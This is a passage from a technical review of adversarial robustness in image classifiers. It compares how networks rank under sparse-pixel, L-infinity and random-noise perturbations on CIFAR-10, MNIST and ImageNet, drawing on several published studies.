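JSMA, the saliency-based attack in the 2018 paper, produced a near tie between the two networks, but one could still be much easier to fool than the other under a stronger attack. In Croce and colleagues' ImageNet tests with 50 pixels, the VGG network's error rate was 42.6% under a white-box attack adapted from JSMA and 98.2% under Sparse-RS.

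CNN-L2's lead under swaps may also not carry over fully, because the smoothing explanation relies on random errors cancelling, and an attacker can prevent that. If ten of the 64 values in an 8 × 8 window each change by 1, their average typically moves by about 0.05 when the directions are random, but by about 0.16 when an attacker changes all ten in the same direction. The large filter still dilutes each change, so CNN-L2 could keep some advantage, but the random test doesn't measure how much.

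A direct test would run Sparse-AutoAttack on CNN-L2, CNN, WRN and WRN-Nat with limits of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 pixels, using the same 1,000 pictures for each. Zhong and Liu report that 1,000 pictures took 148 minutes on one graphics processor, for a robust ResNet-18 with a limit of 20 pixels. Less robust networks of that size should take less time, because the program stops on a picture once an attack succeeds. WRN is much larger, so each query takes longer. The tester should repeat the test with limits on features instead of pixels, since the ranking could depend on which is limited.

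### When a random sweep is enough

A random sweep is enough when the damage is random. If a camera maker wants to know how often a classifier will fail after 1% of a sensor's pixels die, the average over random positions is the right quantity, and an attack that searches for harmful pixels would greatly overestimate the failure rate. The random changes still have to resemble the fault, so the test should use extreme replacement rather than swaps for pixels stuck at black or white, and alter whole rows for a fault that disables a whole row.

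A sweep can also screen models, but only to reject them. If a model's accuracy is low under random changes, its worst-case accuracy is at least as low, apart from sampling error, so confirming this with thousands of queries per picture is unnecessary. A model with high accuracy still needs testing with a search. If Schott and colleagues had rejected every classifier below 80% under noise at 12 pixels, they would have rightly dropped the L-infinity defence, but they would also have passed the ordinary network, which the Pointwise attack reduced to 19% accuracy.

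Any claim about security, such as that a model is "robust to L0 perturbations" or safer than another model against someone who can alter pixels, requires testing with an attack that searches for harmful pixels. The tester should run both a gradient-based and a black-box search at several limits, starting from a single pixel, and report the unit used for the limits, the number of queries and the number of restarts. The tester can check the search by running random replacement on the same pictures with the same limits. If accuracy is clearly higher under the search than under random replacement, the search isn't working.

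## Whether other studies find the same reversal

The 2018 result came from one pair of networks, CNN-L2 and WRN, which differed in architecture, size and training recipe. Other researchers have tested other networks with both sparse and L-infinity changes, but many of their results are not reversals, in which model A beats model B in one test and loses to it in the other. If a defence helps against L-infinity attacks but makes no difference against sparse ones, the defended model beats the undefended one in the first test and only ties with it in the second.

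### Few-pixel and L-infinity attacks on the same networks

In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, Kotyan and Vargas (2019) ran two black-box attacks on seven undefended CIFAR-10 networks and three defences. The few-pixel attack changes up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 whole pixels by any amount. The threshold attack can change every feature, but by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 brightness levels out of 255. Both try to lower the network's confidence in the true class.

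In the few-pixel attack, a candidate has five numbers for each pixel, two for its position and three for its colour, so changing ten pixels takes 50 numbers. A candidate in the threshold attack needs all 3,072. The main search method is CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and queries the network with each one. It then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates that lowered the confidence most, and draws again.

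The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better for the network. The adversarial training used L-infinity PGD.

| Network | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 1 level | 3 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 12% | 52% | 73% | 85% | 33% | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 22% | 52% | 66% | 86% | 3% | 12% | 25% | 57% |
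| CapsNet | 21% | 37% | 49% | 57% | 13% | 34% | 72% | 97% |

At the highest setting, adversarial training cut the success rate of the threshold attack from 83% to 57% but did not change that of the few-pixel attack. The ranking of the two ResNets therefore did not reverse.

CapsNet and the undefended ResNet swapped order between the two attacks. CapsNet is a capsule network, which passes vectors between small groups of neurons instead of single numbers. It was the hardest of the seven undefended networks to fool under the few-pixel attack with ten pixels, but the threshold attack with ten brightness levels fooled it on 97% of pictures. If these rates cover only pictures that the network had labelled correctly, CapsNet keeps about 34% accuracy to ResNet's 14% under the few-pixel attack, but only 2% to ResNet's 16% under the threshold attack.

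The reversal depends on the size of the change to the image. CapsNet was well ahead of ResNet at three brightness levels and fell behind only between five and ten levels. A tester who stopped at three pixels and three levels would have found CapsNet ahead in both tests.

### Sampling error and search strength

Each figure in the table comes from 100 random pictures. For the two ResNets under the ten-pixel attack, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, assuming the samples are independent. The 1-point difference therefore has a 95% interval from roughly −9 to +11, so adversarial training could have helped or hurt by several points. The evidence that CapsNet differs from ResNet is stronger, since its 28-point advantage with ten pixels is 4.6 standard errors and its 14-point disadvantage with ten levels is 3.4. On a second set of pictures, the ten-pixel attack fooled CapsNet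 on 63% and ResNet on 90%, while the ten-level attack fooled CapsNet on 97% and ResNet on 83%.

The choice of search method matters more. Kotyan and Vargas also tried differential evolution, which combines candidates from a population into new ones and keeps the improvements. With this method, the ten-level attack fooled CapsNet on 23% of pictures and ResNet on 82%, so CapsNet looked better in both tests. The reversal appeared only with CMA-ES, which fooled CapsNet on 97%.

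A better few-pixel search might likewise find more of CapsNet's weaknesses and shrink the reversal. The 57% in the table matches the earlier result from differential evolution, while CMA-ES reached only 41% on the same test. The attack failed on 12 of the 100 CapsNet pictures even when it could change 127 pixels, about an eighth of the image. This could reflect real robustness or a search that works poorly on this architecture.

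Kotyan and Vargas also calculated the area under each network's curve for limits up to 127. Of the seven undefended networks, CapsNet ranks first under the few-pixel attack and fourth under the threshold attack. The other six rank in the same order under both attacks: AllConv, DenseNet, ResNet, NIN, WideResNet and LeNet. Only three of the 21 pairs of networks reverse, all involving CapsNet.

The ten-pixel attack and the ten-level threshold attack had similar success rates against the undefended ResNet, 85% and 83%, but only one of the two worked on about 17% of pictures. That implies that roughly 9% of pictures fooled the ResNet only under the few-pixel attack, 7% only under the threshold attack, and 76% under both. If vulnerability to one attack were unrelated to vulnerability to the other, about 27% of pictures would fall to just one, so the attacks tend to fool the same pictures. Part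 of the 17% may also be luck, because both searches use random draws. Running each attack twice would show how often its result for the same picture changes.

Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, the journal version, argue for using only L0 and L-infinity limits. Their example is an unrecognisable picture whose L2 distance from the original is only 356 brightness levels, less than the 765 they give as the largest L2 change to one pixel. The correct maximum is $255\sqrt{3} \approx 442$, since 765 (3 × 255) is the L1 distance, but 356 is still below it. The example is a good reason not to use L2 alone as an attack limit.

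L2 distance is still useful for comparing how much two tests change a picture. On the second set of pictures, successful attacks on ResNet at the highest setting had an average L2 distance of 343 levels with the few-pixel attack and 65 with the threshold attack. A setting of ten therefore means a much larger change in the few-pixel attack than in the threshold attack.

### A task where the trade-off is unavoidable

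In some tasks, every classifier faces a trade-off between types of robustness, though CapsNet's reversal could still be a quirk of its architecture. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this trade-off for a made-up task with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. One strong feature, $x_0$, usually equals the label. The other $d$ features are weak. Each is a random number with variance 1 and a mean of only $y\eta$, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$. The sum of thousands of weak features predicts the label well, although a single one is almost useless.

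An L-infinity attack that shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$ makes the weak features look like those of the opposite label. An L1 attack with a limit of 2 can flip the strong feature between +1 and −1. An input labelled +1 after the L-infinity attack and an input labelled −1 after the L1 attack therefore both have a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. No classifier can tell them apart, so any classifier that labels one correctly mislabels the other.

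Let $p$ be the probability that a classifier answers +1 to this mixture, and $q$ the probability that it answers +1 to the opposite mixture. If both labels are equally common, its accuracies under the two attacks are:

$$\text{acc}_\infty=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+p-q)\qquad\qquad \text{acc}_1=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+q-p)$$

These add up to 1, so no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy against the two attacks, the same as guessing. The L1 attack changes only one feature, so the proof also applies to an L0 attack limited to one feature.

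The theorem concerns attacks, but random swaps are easy to add to the task. Suppose there are 3,071 weak features, $\alpha=2$, and the strong feature is always correct. One classifier uses only the strong feature and another adds up the weak ones:

| Classifier | Clean | Every feature shifted by 0.07 | One chosen feature shifted by 2 | 26% of features swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 100% | 100% | 0% | 87% |
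| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Random swaps reverse the L-infinity ranking here too, once they affect more than about 4.7% of the features. Even at 26%, they lower the first classifier's accuracy by only 13 percentage points, because they usually miss the strong feature. An attacker who knows which feature to change reduces that accuracy to 0%.

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such tasks are much simpler than real data. In a photograph, thousands of features carry overlapping information about the object, so a classifier has more options than these two.

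### Training against L-infinity and L1 attacks

To measure the trade-off on CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained the WideResNet of Mądry and colleagues against L-infinity changes of 4/255, against L1 changes of 2,000/255, and against both. The L1 limit is about 7.8, enough to change almost eight features from 0 to 1. The table below gives accuracy on 1,000 test pictures. Training for the last row used whichever attack did more harm to each picture. The last column counts a picture as correct only if the network withstood both kinds of attack.

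| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| L-infinity and L1 | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The ranking of the L-infinity and L1 networks clearly reverses, with each doing best against the kind of attack it was trained on. But L-infinity training still helped against L1 attacks, raising accuracy from 0% to 16.4%. The network trained on both scored about 5 points lower than the L-infinity network under L-infinity attacks and about 4 points lower than the L1 network under L1 attacks, a much milder trade-off than in the made-up task.

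On MNIST, the ranking reverses under some attacks but not others. The next table compares an undefended network with one trained against L-infinity changes of 0.3. SLIDE is an L1 attack that uses gradients to change many features per step, and the Pointwise attack needs only the predicted label. The L1 limit is 10.

| MNIST network | L-infinity | SLIDE | Pointwise | Worst of all L1 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
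| Undefended | 0.0% | 13.0% | 72.1% | 12.4% |
| L-infinity training | 91.1% | 66.9% | 15.0% | 12.1% |

Under L1 attacks, the defended network leads by 54 points if only SLIDE is used, but the undefended network leads by 57 points if only the Pointwise attack is used. Despite this apparent reversal, the two networks tie when each picture is scored by its worst result across the attacks.

SLIDE does not reveal the defended network's weakness because the network's first layer thresholds its input. Background pixels fall below the threshold, so their gradient is zero and gives SLIDE no information about which ones are worth changing. The Pointwise attack avoids this problem, but it is weak against the undefended network. Schott and colleagues found that Pointwise needed to change fewer pixels to fool the L-infinity-defended network than an ordinary one, and this result may therefore exaggerate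 the reversal under searched attacks.

### Impulse noise on CIFAR-10

Random damage gives the clearest evidence that L-infinity training can help outside its own norm. CIFAR-10-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test pictures at five levels of severity. One is impulse noise, which sets randomly chosen features to 0 or 1. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the released PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues on a version of this benchmark and report these average accuracies over the five levels:

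| Training | Impulse noise | Contrast | Fog | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet | 53.3% | 92.2% | 90.4% | 76.3% |
| L-infinity PGD | 68.8% | 77.0% | 72.7% | 80.9% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation up to 0.1 | 81.5% | 58.9% | 71.5% | 81.2% |

The PGD-trained network was 15.5 points ahead of the standard one under impulse noise. In the 2018 swap test, WRN also did better than WRN-Nat at 26%, so there was no reversal between the defended and undefended networks in either test.

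In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) measured average L2 distances for the benchmark's impulse noise, from 3.08 at the mildest level to 8.20 at the most severe. By the earlier formula for extreme replacement, these distances correspond to changing about 1% to 7% of the features. The most severe level moves a picture about as far as swapping 26% of its features, which has an estimated distance of 8.0, but it changes only about a quarter as many features.

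PGD training made the network worse under low contrast and fog, which could matter for the swap test because swapping also lowers contrast. The mildest contrast setting in CIFAR-10-C keeps about 75% of the contrast, roughly as much as a 26% swap does, and the PGD-trained network still had 86.7% accuracy there. Lost contrast alone therefore explains little of WRN's fall to 31.7% under swaps, though it might do more harm when combined with speckle.

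Ford and colleagues give a reason to expect robustness to noise and attacks to improve together. Suppose a linear classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy versions of a picture, where $\mu$ is below a half and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The L2 distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is then:

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is only 0.23 from the original picture, while a typical noisy picture is 5.54 away. The error rate in noise must fall for the nearest error to move farther away. Their deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet roughly followed this relationship.

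However, the formula connects random noise to L2 attacks but not directly to L-infinity attacks, so classifiers can still rank differently under L-infinity attacks than under random noise.

Ford and colleagues found an exception on MNIST. Under pepper noise (usually random black specks) with a probability of 0.2, an ordinary network had 81.4% accuracy and the L-infinity defence had 27.5%, compared with 99.2% and 98.4% on clean images. This is a true reversal, and because the changes are random, it does not depend on the strength of a search.

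### Mild and strong L-infinity training

Whether a defence helps can depend on the bound used in training. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with different L-infinity bounds and averaged their accuracy over the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. Standard training gave 74.5%, a bound of 1/255 gave 82.7%, and the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%. In contrast, Ford and colleagues' PGD-trained network beat the standard one on average. Kireev and colleagues attribute differences from the earlier numbers to their different architecture and training settings.

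An average over corruptions can hide a gain under impulse noise. Kireev and colleagues report separate results for networks trained with L2 attacks:

| L2 limit in training | Impulse noise | Fog | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 51.5% | 88.5% | 74.6% |
| 0.1 | 75.1% | 77.5% | **83.4%** |
| 0.5 | **79.7%** | 61.5% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 54.1% | 73.7% |

At a limit of 1, the average is slightly lower than with standard training, but accuracy under impulse noise is 23.5 points higher. The same may be true of the L-infinity network trained at 8/255, so its low average is not evidence that it would do badly under swaps.

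On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, adversarial training with the best L-infinity bound tried raised average corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 47.7%. Kireev and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adversarially trained ImageNet models did no better than standard ones on corrupted images.

File format can affect such comparisons too. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise and found 66.4% accuracy under impulse noise added in memory, compared with 38.0% for a standard network. On the released JPEG files, the figures were 37.7% and 34.7%, so the lead shrank from 28 points to 3. Saving a scrambled test set in a lossless format would avoid this problem. The CIFAR-10-C files are not JPEG-compressed.

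### People, and networks trained on noise

People seem to handle a new kind of noise more easily than networks do. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) reports that networks trained and tested on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, recognised objects better than people did. But networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise, although the two look similar to people.

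This failure is not universal. In the CIFAR-10 table above, training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy under impulse noise from 53.3% to 81.5%. Kireev and colleagues found that the mix of training pictures matters: a network trained only on noisy pictures had 76.8% accuracy under impulse noise, while one trained on half noisy and half clean pictures had 87.3%. (The second network also saw stronger noise, so the clean pictures may not account for the whole gain.)

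A network trained on swapped pixels could therefore do very well on a swap test without becoming robust to other random changes. Its high score would be weak evidence of how it compares with people, who need no such training.

### Vision transformers under random noise

Recent studies have mostly compared architectures. A vision transformer divides a picture into square patches and relates them to one another, so information can cross the whole picture in a single layer. *HOLE* (2025) reports that salt-and-pepper noise at a probability of 0.10 reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 89.5% to 10.0%, the level of guessing among ten classes, and a vision transformer's from 96% to 62.0%.

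The transformer also did much better under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, keeping more than 89% accuracy while the ResNet-50 kept 63.0%. By the earlier formulas, the salt-and-pepper noise moves a 32 × 32 picture by an L2 distance of about 9.8, compared with 5.5 for the Gaussian noise, so some of the extra harm from salt-and-pepper noise may come from its larger size.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combines random noise with adversarial patches, small regions that an attacker designs to cause a wrong label. With a patch and impulse noise together, a ResNet-18 was only 1.64% accurate. Adding impulse noise to the patch also raised the attack success rate against a transformer, ViT-B/16, about eightfold, from 0.71% to 5.70%, though the transformer remained far more robust than the ResNet-18.

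Neither comparison isolates the effect of the architecture, since preprocessing can also change the result. Before a picture enters a network, the program usually subtracts a fixed mean from each channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. Dividing by a smaller number enlarges any noise along with the picture. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025), the same pretrained transformer had 76.3% test accuracy under noise with one standard set of these constants and 64.6% with another. Comparisons of a transformer with a convolutional network should therefore report the constants for both.

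These transformer results cover noise and patches but not L-infinity attacks, so they can't show whether the ranking would reverse. A direct test would compare a standard and an L-infinity-trained version of the same transformer on both a swap sweep and AutoAttack.

### Where the ranking reverses

On MNIST, L-infinity training can make a network do worse than an undefended one under random or sparse changes, but on CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained networks usually match or beat undefended ones. The reversals on CIFAR-10 involve different architectures, such as CapsNet and ResNet or CNN-L2 and WRN, or networks trained against different norms.

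The last column below compares each ranking with the one under L-infinity attacks.

| Study | Perturbation | Random or searched | Models | Ranking reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues | Feature swaps, CIFAR-10 | Random | CNN-L2 and WRN | Yes, above about 11%, compared with small L-infinity bounds |
| Galloway and colleagues | Feature swaps, CIFAR-10 | Random | WRN and WRN-Nat | No at 26%; WRN ahead |
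| Kotyan and Vargas | Up to 10 pixels, CIFAR-10 | Searched | ResNet with and without L-infinity training | No; the defence gained nothing |
| Kotyan and Vargas | Up to 10 pixels, CIFAR-10 | Searched | CapsNet and ResNet | Yes, at the highest setting |
| Tramèr and Boneh | L1 changes, CIFAR-10 | Searched | L-infinity-trained and undefended | No; the defence helped somewhat |
| Tramèr and Boneh | L1 changes, CIFAR-10 | Searched | L-infinity-trained and L1-trained | Yes |
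| Tramèr and Boneh | L1 changes, MNIST | Searched | L-infinity-trained and undefended | Only under the Pointwise attack; a tie under all attacks combined |
| Schott and colleagues | Salt-and-pepper noise, MNIST | Random, with several draws | L-infinity-trained and undefended | Yes |
| Zhong and Liu | Up to 20 pixels, CIFAR-10 | Searched | L-infinity-trained and undefended | No; the defences helped slightly |
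| Ford and colleagues | Impulse noise, CIFAR-10 | Random | L-infinity-trained and standard | No; the defence helped |
| Ford and colleagues | Pepper noise, MNIST | Random | L-infinity-trained and standard | Yes |
| Kireev and colleagues | 15 corruptions, CIFAR-10 | Random and fixed | L-infinity-trained and standard | No at 1/255; nearly level at 8/255 |
| *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* | Salt-and-pepper and uniform noise | Random | People and noise-trained networks | No L-infinity comparison |
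| *HOLE* | Salt-and-pepper noise, CIFAR-10 | Random | ResNet-50 and vision transformer | No L-infinity comparison |
| *The Unseen Adversaries* | Patches with added noise | Both | Convolutional networks and transformers | No L-infinity comparison |
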